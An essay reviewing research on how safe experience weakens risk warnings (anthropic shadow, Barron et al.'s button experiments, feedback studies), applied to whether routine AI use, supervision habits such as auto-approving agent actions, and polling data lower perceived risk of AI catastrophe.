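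Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because there is no reference class, or set of similar past events, from which to calculate them. The same objection applies to calculating a low risk from years of harmless use, because that treats those years as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for more evidence about AI's effects and for making resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, central to managing the risks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also favours monitoring AI after release, because some harms emerge only when systems, people and institutions interact.

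### Catastrophes that leave no one to record them

Extinction raises a further problem, because people can look back only on a history in which it didn't happen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record misleadingly reassuring. (The word "anthropic" here refers to the conditions for human existence, not to the AI company.)

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Over one million years, 50% of possible histories have no eruption, 5% have one that humanity survives and 45% end in extinction. Only 5/55 of survivors, or 9.1%, would find an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. As the chance of survival approaches zero, so does the share of survivors who find an eruption. Ćirković and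 colleagues conclude that history offers no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because survivors should also consider how unlikely their survival would have been if eruptions were common. Suppose they find two eruptions in the past 22 periods of a million years, a rate of 9.1%. Humanity would have had about a 2 in a million chance of lasting that long if the true chance of an eruption per period were 50%, and a 15% chance if it were 9.1%. Together, their survival and the two eruptions favour 9.1% over 50% by about 5,000 to 1. The ratio would be the same if the eruptions had been harmless, so the survivors have no reason to correct the observed rate upwards.

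Thomas compares survivors on Earth with an observer on Mars. Only the observer on Mars could have seen humanity die out, but Thomas argues that both should reach the same estimate because they know the same facts about Earth's past.

A familiar analogy for the opposite view is that catching only large fish in a net with six-inch holes is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. Thomas replies that the size of the holes usually does not depend on the fish in the pond, whereas humanity's long survival depends directly on how dangerous its surroundings are. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a related point about an imaginary planet. Over many simulated histories, a selected group of observers would misjudge the rate of catastrophes on average, but that does not mean they should adjust their estimates for having been selected.

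Thomas's argument seems stronger, although it relies on a disputed view of how to reason about chances when the outcome affects how many people exist. The argument supports learning from survival only if the hazard was present during the period survived. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, so the rule of three puts its natural extinction risk, if constant, below about 1 in 67,000 a year. For a hazard that has existed for only five years, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 45% a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

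## Warnings given to people who have had safe experience

Someone who knows the true odds of a loss learns nothing about them from a run of safe trials. A 1 in 1,000 chance per trial is still 1 in 1,000 after 50 trials without a loss. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether people act accordingly, and whether it matters if they read a warning before or after the safe trials. Participants had an accurate description of a rare loss and, in the results that follow, never saw it happen. Among laboratory studies, this one most closely matches the situation of people who use AI systems without incident and also hear warnings about them.

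The painkiller Vioxx was one of the cases that prompted the research. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in May 1999 and added its strongest type of warning, about heart attacks, in April 2002. By then, millions of people were taking the drug every day. The manufacturer later withdrew it from sale, and 9% of current users told a pollster that they had kept taking it until their prescription ran out.

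### The same warning, 50 rounds apart

In Study 1, 62 students each made 100 choices between two unmarked buttons. One always paid $0.10, while the other paid $0.13 but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $15. After each choice, students saw only the outcome of the button they had pressed.

The researchers randomly assigned students to read a warning either before the first round or after round 50. The warning stated the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 and explained that there was no other way to lose money. Students who read it late also learned that the risk had been there from the start. The researchers excluded the four students who lost $15 because they were studying people with only safe experience.

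Students who received the warning late chose the risky button in 84% of rounds before reading it. The warning reduced their risk-taking, but in the second half, when everyone had read it, they still chose the risky button 19% more often than students who had read it at the start. This apparently means 19 percentage points, or about 63% compared with 44%. With so few students, the difference was only marginally significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10), so Study 1 is weak evidence by itself.

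Study 1 was also flawed because students who read the warning early pressed the risky button less often, so they saw fewer of its good results. In Study 2, the researchers showed the outcomes of both buttons after every choice, so that everyone in the analysis saw the same 50 pairs of safe outcomes in the first half. Study 3 kept this change and postponed any $15 loss until the end of the session, so nobody could see a loss during the task and the researchers didn't have to exclude anyone.

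| Study | Participants | Chose the risky button in rounds 51–100, early warning | Chose the risky button in rounds 51–100, late warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only the chosen button's outcome shown | 62 | 44% | About 63% |
| 2: both outcomes shown | 67 | 53% | 80% |
| 3: both outcomes shown, any loss postponed | 46 | 46% | 71% |

The differences in Studies 2 and 3 were statistically significant and larger than the one in Study 1. A more recent paper, *Better early than never*, had similar results with many more people. Its three experiments, with 1,037 participants, found that descriptions influenced choices more when people read them before gaining experience than afterwards.

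The students who took more risk weren't making a mistake by the usual standard. The risky button paid an average of 11.5 cents a round, compared with 10 cents for the safe one. Over 50 rounds, it would earn an extra 74 cents on average, with a 4.9% chance of at least one $15 loss. A reasonable person could accept or refuse that gamble. The puzzle is why two groups made different choices after receiving the same information in a different order.

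### Primacy and initial history

For someone who updates beliefs by Bayes's rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that the warning is accurate and that the risky button never causes a loss. If the warning is accurate, the chance of 50 safe rounds is 0.999^50, or 95.1%. If there is no risk, it is 100%. After both the warning and the safe rounds, the student's belief in the warning should be:

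(0.5 × 0.951) / (0.5 × 0.951 + 0.5 × 1) = 48.7%

The calculation is the same whether the warning or the safe rounds came first. Fifty safe rounds are very weak evidence against a 1-in-1,000 risk, so the student should trust the warning almost as much as before.

The late group was less cautious. A simple possible explanation is that students found a warning less believable when it appeared halfway through a game that had gone well, though the studies did not measure how much students believed it. A late warning might also make a less ideal reasoner suspect other hidden dangers, but that would have made the late group more cautious.

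Barron and colleagues explain the difference by two effects. In the primacy effect, people give more weight to a warning they receive when they start making decisions. In the initial history effect, an early warning leads people to begin with the safe option, which they then tend to keep choosing. In all three studies, the longer students had just been pressing a button, the more likely they were to press it again.

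The researchers used a statistical model of each student's last five choices to separate the effects. The model estimated a difference of about 35 percentage points between the groups immediately after round 50, and old habits (the initial history effect) accounted for about 80% of it. This effect faded quickly and, averaged over the second half, accounted for 10% to 30% of the difference, with primacy accounting for the rest.

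The primacy share also depends on habit. The model estimated a direct difference in preference of only about 7 points, and this difference grew as students repeated their new choices. The model included only the previous five rounds, so some of the effect attributed to primacy could be longer-lasting habit. The split between the two effects is therefore less certain than the overall effect of timing.

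Prospect theory suggests another explanation. Students who were used to earning 13 cents might have regarded 10 cents as a loss and gambled to avoid it. In the standard versions of the theory that the researchers tried, this effect changed the rate of risky choices by at most about 10 percentage points. It would have to be six to nine times as large to explain how strongly students' choices depended on their previous ones.

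### Warnings without decisions

An early warning may work only if people start making decisions soon after reading it. In Study 4, 60 students first watched 50 pairs of outcomes without choosing or earning anything. Some read the warning before this stage and others after it, and all then made 50 choices for money. The timing of the warning made no significant difference. Even those who read it first chose the risky button 77% of the time, compared with 44% to 53% in the earlier studies.

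Barron and colleagues conclude that a warning should coincide with people's first decisions. Study 4 supports this only weakly, because it had about 30 students in each group and could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Better early than never* did find an effect of timing when people gained their experience by sampling outcomes. In those experiments, seeing or not seeing the rare event while sampling did not influence people who had read the description first.

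In Study 5, fifty students chose between two options without any experience of them. They read full descriptions of both and committed to 100 plays at once. Of those who had to pick one option for all 100 plays, 28% picked the risky one. Those who could divide the plays gave the risky option 24% of their plays on average, and only one of them chose a mixture.

The risky option offered about a 90% chance of earning $13 instead of $10, but a single $15 loss would leave the student about $2 down. Most students evidently didn't think the extra $3 was worth the risk. Barron and colleagues infer that an early warning moves people closer to what they want when fully informed. That is plausible, but choices from description are also biased, so they are not a neutral measure of what people want.

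### Drugs, downloads and recalled products

In 1995, when about 5 million Americans were using the stomach drug cisapride, the Food and Drug Administration ordered a prominent warning on its label. The agency had received 61 reports of harm, including four deaths. Use then fell by 17% among new users but rose by 2% among repeat users, according to research that Barron and colleagues cite.

This is what one would expect if safe experience weakens warnings, but repeat users also differed from new ones in other ways. They knew that the drug helped them, and they had learned something about how they reacted to it. If some patients are much more vulnerable than others, a person who has taken a drug safely for a year has some reason to feel less at risk than a new patient. The students had no such reason, because their button was equally dangerous for everyone.

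Barron and colleagues also describe the American record industry's campaign against illegal downloading in 2003. The industry sued 261 people, and by January 2004 downloading had fallen by 14%. Yet the average number of files per user rose from 59 to 63. This might mean that the lawsuits had less effect on heavy users, but the average would also rise if light users stopped and everyone else carried on as before.

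The longer people have owned a product, the less likely they are to respond to a recall. This is also true of cars, where people who have owned theirs for more than two years are less likely to have the repair done. Safe use may have reassured them, although an old car may also seem less worth repairing. No one randomly assigned who got an early warning in any of these cases, so they are only suggestive evidence that the laboratory effect matters in ordinary life.

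Researchers who study warning labels call the broader pattern the familiarity effect. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* reviews many studies in which people who were more familiar with a product were less likely to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. But how familiar people feel with a product is only weakly related to how much they have used it. In Conzola's own experiments, advertisements made people feel more familiar with products without significantly changing how safe they thought the products were or how much of the warnings they remembered. Feeling familiar with a product may therefore affect how people respond to warnings differently than having used it safely does.

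### When feedback competes with a full description

Students in Studies 1 to 3 learned about the loss only from the warning. In other experiments, people read a complete description and then saw outcomes that agreed with it. Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), in *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, found that people given both a description and feedback chose much like people given only feedback. They suggested that people ignore a description once they have experience.

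Erev, Ert and colleagues, in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), examined the change within the same people. They tried to reproduce 14 known patterns in risky choice in one experiment. In most of these patterns, people do not simply pick the option with the highest average payoff. In the main condition, 125 students faced 30 problems and made 25 choices in each. The screen showed the payoffs and, in nearly all the problems, the odds. Students made the first five choices without feedback, then saw the outcomes of both options after every choice.

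All 14 patterns appeared, but most of those known from described gambles disappeared or reversed after a few rounds of feedback. The table shows five of the problems.

| Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble before feedback | Chose the gamble with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing 1 | 5% chance of losing 20 | 49% | 63% |
| Gaining 1 | 5% chance of gaining 20 | 39% | 33% |
| Gaining 2 | 1% chance of gaining 101, otherwise gaining 1 | 55% | 43% |
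| Gaining 3 | 80% chance of gaining 4 | 42% | 60% |
| Losing 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 49% | 40% |

In every row, feedback moved choices towards the option that usually gives the better result. Each time they chose, the students could read that the gamble had a 5% chance of losing 20, yet most came to prefer it. Many players in the village experiments also took the risk with a table of the dangers in front of them.

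The change in the first row is smaller than it may sound, because students were almost evenly split before feedback and moved only to a moderate preference. Erev and colleagues found little overweighting of described rare events at the start, perhaps because probabilities of 1% and 5% weren't low enough. Erev notes that in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, only 20% of people preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 to a sure loss of 5.

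Feedback doesn't necessarily lead people to disregard a rare loss that makes an option clearly worse on average. In another problem, students chose between a sure 19 and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 20. The gamble returned slightly more nine times in ten but averaged only 16. Students continued to prefer the sure 19 after feedback.

In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) question whether people take more risk with feedback because they have experienced the outcomes. In seven experiments with 540 people, participants took more risk with described gambles when they received feedback. When they knew in advance that feedback was coming, they generally took more risk from their first choice, before they had seen any outcome. They were also less likely to repeat a risky choice after it paid off,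 which is hard to explain if they were learning to gamble from good outcomes.

Feedback may increase risk-taking through curiosity when people see only the outcome of their own choice, and through anticipated regret when they see both outcomes. People expect to be annoyed if they take the safe option and then see that the gamble would have paid more. Anticipated regret should therefore favour gambles with a rare loss, because they pay more than the safe option most of the time. As predicted, when both outcomes were shown, feedback increased risk-taking most when the gamble had a 90% chance of paying off.

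Most of these experiments involved gains, and the lowest probability was 10%, so they provide little evidence about very rare disasters. Feedback alone cannot explain why a late warning has less effect, because both groups in the studies by Barron and colleagues had the same feedback in the second half. But some of the shift that researchers attribute to uneventful experience may come from people knowing that they will see the result.

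### When people continue to use a description

Descriptions can still influence people who have experience. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018), in *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*, argue that earlier researchers found little effect from descriptions because their tasks were easy to learn by trial and error. The tasks had only two buttons and a few outcomes, so people soon learned most of what a description could have told them.

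They therefore used a harder task, in which 100 people recruited online each drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks lost 25 points per card on average, and the other two gained 25. One of the losing decks gave 100 points on 90% of its cards and took away 1,150 on the rest, so it looked excellent until the loss appeared. Half of the participants could see the contents of each deck written below it.

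People who had descriptions of the decks drew 74% of their cards from the two good decks, compared with 56% for people without them. The difference narrowed only slightly with experience, to 79% and 64% in the last 20 draws. A second experiment with 100 people and shuffled decks gave similar results. Even with the descriptions in view, people took about a fifth of their last cards from decks that lost points on average.

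In a third experiment, the researchers varied the number of options and outcomes. Descriptions had little influence in simple tasks, the most in moderately complex ones, and less again when the task was too complex to describe briefly. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues had earlier found, in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience* (2016), that people discounted descriptions without ignoring them completely, and gave less weight to those that seemed implausible given the outcomes they had seen.

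Unlike most of these descriptions, a warning about a catastrophe that has never happened gives people information that their experience so far can't. That should make it more useful than a description of two simple buttons, but it may also seem implausible to someone who has seen only safe outcomes. Study 1 by Barron and colleagues illustrates both points. Students took less risk after reading a late warning, but more than if they had read it at the start.

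### Climate warnings

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used this research to explain why governments and citizens in many countries showed so little concern about climate change. She argued that worry leads people to take precautions, and that recent personal experience strongly influences how they judge a risk. At the time, most people knew about dangerous climate change mainly from scientists' descriptions, and their own experience gave them little cause for alarm.

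Hertwig and Wulff likewise suggest that safe experience may help explain why early climate warnings had little effect. On this view, the warnings were late in the sense used above, because people had already lived through many years of ordinary weather and burned fuel without obvious harm.

The argument fits the experiments but does not test them. Climate change develops gradually, and one household's precautions barely reduce its own risk, so a person could be very worried and still change little. Weber herself says worry may be necessary for people to act but not sufficient.

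She recommends making people feel the danger, for example by simulating what climate change would do to their homes or to places they value. This would give a description some of the force of experience. She also cautions that greater concern about climate change could reduce concern about other risks.

### Making a warning last

The best-supported advice is to warn people before they build up a record of safe use. Barron and colleagues suggest that rehearsing decisions could help when people can't be warned as they make their first real ones. They cite a 2004 study in which teenage girls used an interactive DVD about sexually transmitted diseases, watching scenes and choosing what they would do. The DVD reduced risky behaviour and infections more than a book with the same information. The DVD and the book also differed in other ways, so making choices may not have been the reason.

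Early warnings aren't always possible. A rare side effect may not become visible until a very large number of patients have taken the drug, and larger trials cost money. Barron and colleagues suggest that a late warning may need to be more prominent and thorough to overcome habit, although they did not test this. But a more thorough warning could become too complex, which would lead people to use it less.

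A warning can also state the risk over the number of times people are likely to take it. If the uses are independent, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per use becomes a chance of 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%, that the harm happens at least once in 1,000 uses. The chance is below 100% because the harm may happen more than once in some runs of 1,000 uses and not at all in others.

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one harm |
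|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A risk of 1 in 1,000 per use adds up to a 63% risk over 1,000 uses, which someone who uses a product once a day reaches in under three years. Both figures describe the same danger, but the per-use figure is easy to dismiss each time. Barron and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Shaklee and Fischhoff, who found that people tend to misjudge a risk when a warning covers a different period from the one they have in mind. Hertwig and Wulff similarly note that young smokers may see little or no danger in each cigarette, even though the risk of lung cancer builds up over decades.

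The evidence that such figures make people more careful is indirect. In Study 5, students who committed to 100 plays at once mostly chose the safe option, but they had no experience with the buttons, and nobody told them that the chance of a loss over 100 plays was 9.5%. Barron and colleagues cite earlier research in which people facing many plays became more willing to choose the option with the higher average payoff. Stating a risk over many uses could therefore encourage people to take it if they expect the gains to outweigh the losses. This is less likely when the harm is death or another loss that later gains can't make up for.

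A figure of 63% in a warning would be far too high if all the uses succeeded or failed together, as they might with copies of one AI model.

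## Does uneventful use of AI lower perceived catastrophic risk?

The experiments suggest an argument that using AI makes people less worried about an AI catastrophe. It has three premises:

1. Most AI use contains no sign of a catastrophe.
2. When a rare harm keeps failing to occur, people give it less weight.
3. This lower weight carries over from the tools people use today to catastrophes that future systems might cause.

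The conclusion depends on all three parts of the argument, but no published study seems to have tested them together. The support comes from separate evidence about what users see, how they supervise AI systems and what they tell pollsters. That evidence is weakest for the step from today's tools to future systems.

### What users see

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody has experienced one while using AI. People also build up uneventful experience quickly. Anthropic found that people who use Claude Code, its AI agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. An agent can take actions, such as running programs, as well as write text.

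Most actions that AI agents take would cause little harm even if they went wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took for Anthropic's customers. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and couldn't always distinguish real ones from tests.

About 80% of the actions came from agents that seemed to have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement that a person approve certain steps. The safeguards may therefore explain part of the clean record. A user who has seen an agent do no harm under supervision has learned much less about what it would do unsupervised.

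Everyday use still involves some trouble. People interrupted Claude Code most often to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. University students in *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) worried about accuracy and privacy but often kept using AI, while checking its answers against other sources or changing what they told it.

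AI users encounter small errors, unlike the students in the warning experiments by Barron and colleagues, whose risky button paid 13 cents every time. It's unclear how these errors affect users' views of catastrophic risk. The errors might work like near misses and remind people that the technology can fail. But a chatbot that gets a date wrong may also seem too incompetent to threaten anybody, and people who can fix an error in a minute may conclude that AI failures do little harm.

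Under the sample-of-N model, someone who judges AI by recalling past uses could be wary of its errors and still unworried about disaster. Suppose a fifth of their past uses contained a small error and none contained a catastrophe. If they recall three uses at random, the chance that at least one contains an error is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, but they have no catastrophe to recall.

### Letting an agent work unchecked

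The feedback experiments support the idea that people give less weight to a rare harm after many rounds without it, but the larger replication of the village study did not find that players took more risks when told about more rounds without harm. Records of how people supervise AI agents provide a way to test the idea outside the laboratory.

Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code, which by default asked permission before each action. Users could turn on full auto-approval to let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions, they used it in over 40%. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds steadily.

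Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, where a turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. More experienced users did so in about 9%. This suggests that experience didn't simply make people careless, since careless users would have little reason to step in more often.

Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users are watching for rare, serious harm. Most of the common reasons for interrupting were ordinary, such as missing context or a change of plan. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

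Auto-approval might rise with experience for other reasons. For example, manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may just have been finding the setting they would have preferred all along.

The people who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The analysis covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so they must have averaged at least five sessions a day. Suppose that 20% of new users always auto-approve, 80% never do, and the first group is three times as likely to reach 750 sessions. The share of auto-approvers among those who get that far would be:

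(0.20 × 3) / (0.20 × 3 + 0.80 × 1) = 43%

The rate would more than double even though nobody had changed their behaviour. These numbers are invented, but they show that a curve can have this shape without anyone becoming more trusting. Anthropic could check by plotting the same people's first and later sessions separately.

Users may also supervise less because the tool has improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Supervising a more reliable tool less isn't a bias. However, better models don't seem to fully explain the drop in supervision. Between October and January, the length of the longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release.

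Fatigue is another possible explanation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid developers, in which only 13.6% refused one clearly dangerous action placed among routine requests. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This could happen because a run of harmless requests makes people less wary, or because they get bored and stop reading. Giving people a break might help separate the two explanations. If refusals recovered after an hour's rest, fatigue would be the more likely cause, whereas a rate that stayed low for days would suggest that experience was responsible. The developers were also working in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

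The study also differs from the money experiments in that the developers could have recognised the dangerous action by reading the request, whereas a student pressing a risky button can't tell which round will bring the loss. Developers who approved the request presumably didn't read it closely or didn't understand it, which is different from knowing about a small risk and giving it too little weight. Safe experience could still be why they stopped reading.

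In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. They seem to pay attention selectively, and most of the requests they approve are probably safe. These rates don't measure what people believe about the risk. Someone could routinely approve requests and still say in a survey that AI is dangerous, just as students in the experiments overestimated a loss and gambled anyway.

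### From today's tools to future systems

In the laboratory, people learned about a button by pressing it. The experiments don't show that people who have pressed one button safely give less weight to a loss on a button they have never pressed. Using a chatbot a thousand times is like pressing one button a thousand times, while a future system that runs for weeks with little supervision is a different button that nobody has pressed.

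A result from the village game weakly suggests that they might not. Players did not become more likely to move when a disaster struck another village. They seem to have treated each village as a separate risk when the news was bad, though they might treat good news differently.

On the other hand, the options in an experiment look different from one another, while AI systems often don't. People use the word "AI" both for a recipe assistant and for a machine that could end humanity. Someone answering a poll question about "AI" in a few seconds may think of the chatbot they used that morning. Experience with everyday AI therefore more plausibly carries over to poll answers than to the judgement of someone who has thought about what future systems could do.

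Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied how trust in a particular AI system affects the risk people see in it. They had 1,256 people consult one of eight randomly assigned versions of a simulated financial adviser, which differed in whether the adviser had a human photo, a human name and a friendly style of conversation. Afterwards, people rated on a seven-point scale how risky it would be to follow its investment recommendation.

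People who found the adviser more human-like trusted its competence more, and people who trusted its competence more saw less risk. But among people with equal trust, those who found it more human-like saw slightly more risk. The table shows the change in perceived risk associated with each extra point of perceived human-likeness, also on a seven-point scale.

| Self-rated financial knowledge | Through trust in competence | Directly |
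|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.09 | +0.04 (not statistically significant) |
| High | −0.06 | +0.16 |

All of these effects are tiny, and for people who knew more about finance, the direct increase was larger than the decrease through trust. Trust did not differ significantly between the eight designs. The link from human-likeness to trust to lower risk therefore depends on correlations between people's answers, which could arise because some people are more trusting in general.

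Everyone in the study had one short conversation with an adviser and then rated one recommendation from it. Perceived risk hardly changed, even though participants were judging the same adviser they had come to trust. This gives little reason to expect a large effect on the perceived risk of something as remote as human extinction, although months of use could have more effect than a single conversation.

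### Opinion while use has grown

In the United States, worry about AI has mostly risen or stayed level as more people have started using it. If safe use strongly reduced worry, worry would probably have fallen.

The longest of these series is the Pew Research Center's, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 52% in both 2023 and June 2026.

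The overall figure has stayed level since 2023, but there were large changes within age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The decline in the older group is consistent with the idea that familiarity is reassuring, but that idea doesn't explain the rise among adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots.

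The jump before 2023 came as the public was first hearing about chatbots. Pew Research Center (2023) found that even among people who had heard a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned than excited had risen by 16 percentage points since December 2022. However, hearing about AI isn't the same as using it, and much of what people heard was presumably alarming.

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, the kind of decline the argument predicts. By 2026 it was back at 39%, even though more people described themselves as knowledgeable about AI than two years earlier (70% compared with 64%). Adults under 30 had already become more negative by 2025, while the country as a whole was becoming less so. Now 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good.

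Quinnipiac's poll of 19–23 March 2026 found that both AI use and expectations of harm had risen among Americans since April 2025. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

All these questions are about AI in general, so someone might answer them with jobs or schoolwork in mind. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A person could grow more worried about employment and less worried about extinction, and the totals would show only the increased worry.

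YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table combines those who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Dates of the poll | Concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

The first YouGov (2023) poll had 20,810 respondents, and the November one had 1,989. Concern fell by 9 points between April 2023 and March 2025, while AI tools were spreading. This is the best support in the opinion data for the idea that uneventful use is reassuring, but YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen 6 points by June, reversing two-thirds of the fall. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll's was similar, a difference of up to 5.7 points between the two could easily be chance, so the rise is only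 just distinguishable from chance.

By September 2026, the trend in concern about AI ending humanity differed between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives was 44%, almost unchanged from 45%. Concern had risen earlier in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden increase in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival.

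The wording of the extinction question also makes small changes hard to interpret. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the wording ambiguous. "How concerned are you about the possibility" could refer to how likely extinction is or to how much it would matter. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably answer "very concerned".

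Just before the extinction question, YouGov's first April poll had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development. To check whether these questions had affected the answers, YouGov removed the first and moved the second to later in the survey in its next April poll, of 1,000 people. This had almost no effect on the result. But only 43% of people in that poll were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, compared with 46% who were concerned about AI ending it. Since AI is only one of the ways humanity could end, mentioning a specific cause seems to make people more worried.

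The September 2026 edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans, a much higher figure than YouGov's, were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. Quinnipiac asked about future systems and a threat to survival, while YouGov asked about AI and the end of the human race, so the difference between their figures is not a trend.

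National totals can't rule out a modest calming effect. If regular use lowered concern by 5 points among half of all adults, the total would fall by only 2.5 points, and a few months of alarming news could easily hide that. The polls show only that any such effect has been too weak to outweigh everything else that has happened since 2021.

### Users and non-users

Comparing AI users with non-users at the same time avoids the problem of changing news. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if uneventful use lowered perceived risk. The two groups were almost equally worried about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so users weren't simply more anxious about everything.

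More recent comparisons mostly show the opposite, with frequent users more positive about AI than the general public, though these comparisons rarely concern extinction. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 27% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. Among those weekly users, 51% expected a positive effect.

The most detailed figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it less often. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

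| Effect of AI on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much less negative about AI's overall effect, but no less negative about jobs or privacy. If comfort with a tool spread to every risk people associate with AI, heavy users should have been much less negative about jobs and privacy too. They did choose "very negative" less often for both, so their views may be milder. Still, the pattern counts somewhat against the claim that a feeling of safety carries over from everyday use to catastrophe, which is further from a user's experience than privacy is.

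*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers a more distant possibility, AI systems able to have experiences. In its public sample, people who used generative AI more were less likely to agree that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity. But the question compares these systems with AI that has no experiences, so someone could disagree because they think both kinds are equally dangerous.

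Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about it either. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In a YouGov poll, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, about the same as the 41% of all Americans.

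None of these comparisons can show that using AI changes what people think, because users and non-users differ in other ways. Age is one. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Suppose there were only these two age groups, and that using AI had no effect on concern in either. If 80% of frequent users were young but only 20% of non-users were, concern would be:

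Frequent users: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

Non-users: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

Age alone would create a gap of 18 points, not far from the 26 that YouGov found.

Because of politics, regular AI users would now tend to be less worried than other people even if their use had no effect on them. YouGov (2026) found in March that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal Americans. Conservatives are also less worried about AI ending humanity, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar division between the parties. In September, 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

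Worry can also affect who uses AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) used people's concern about AI's effects on society to explain who used generative AI at least once a week. People who think AI is a threat may refuse to use it or stop using it. A one-time survey can't distinguish this from AI use making people less afraid.

Researchers can adjust for age, politics and education, but not for traits they didn't measure, such as how much someone enjoys new technology. They also can't tell from adjustment whether using AI lowers perceived risk or whether people who perceive less risk use AI more.

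### Following the same people

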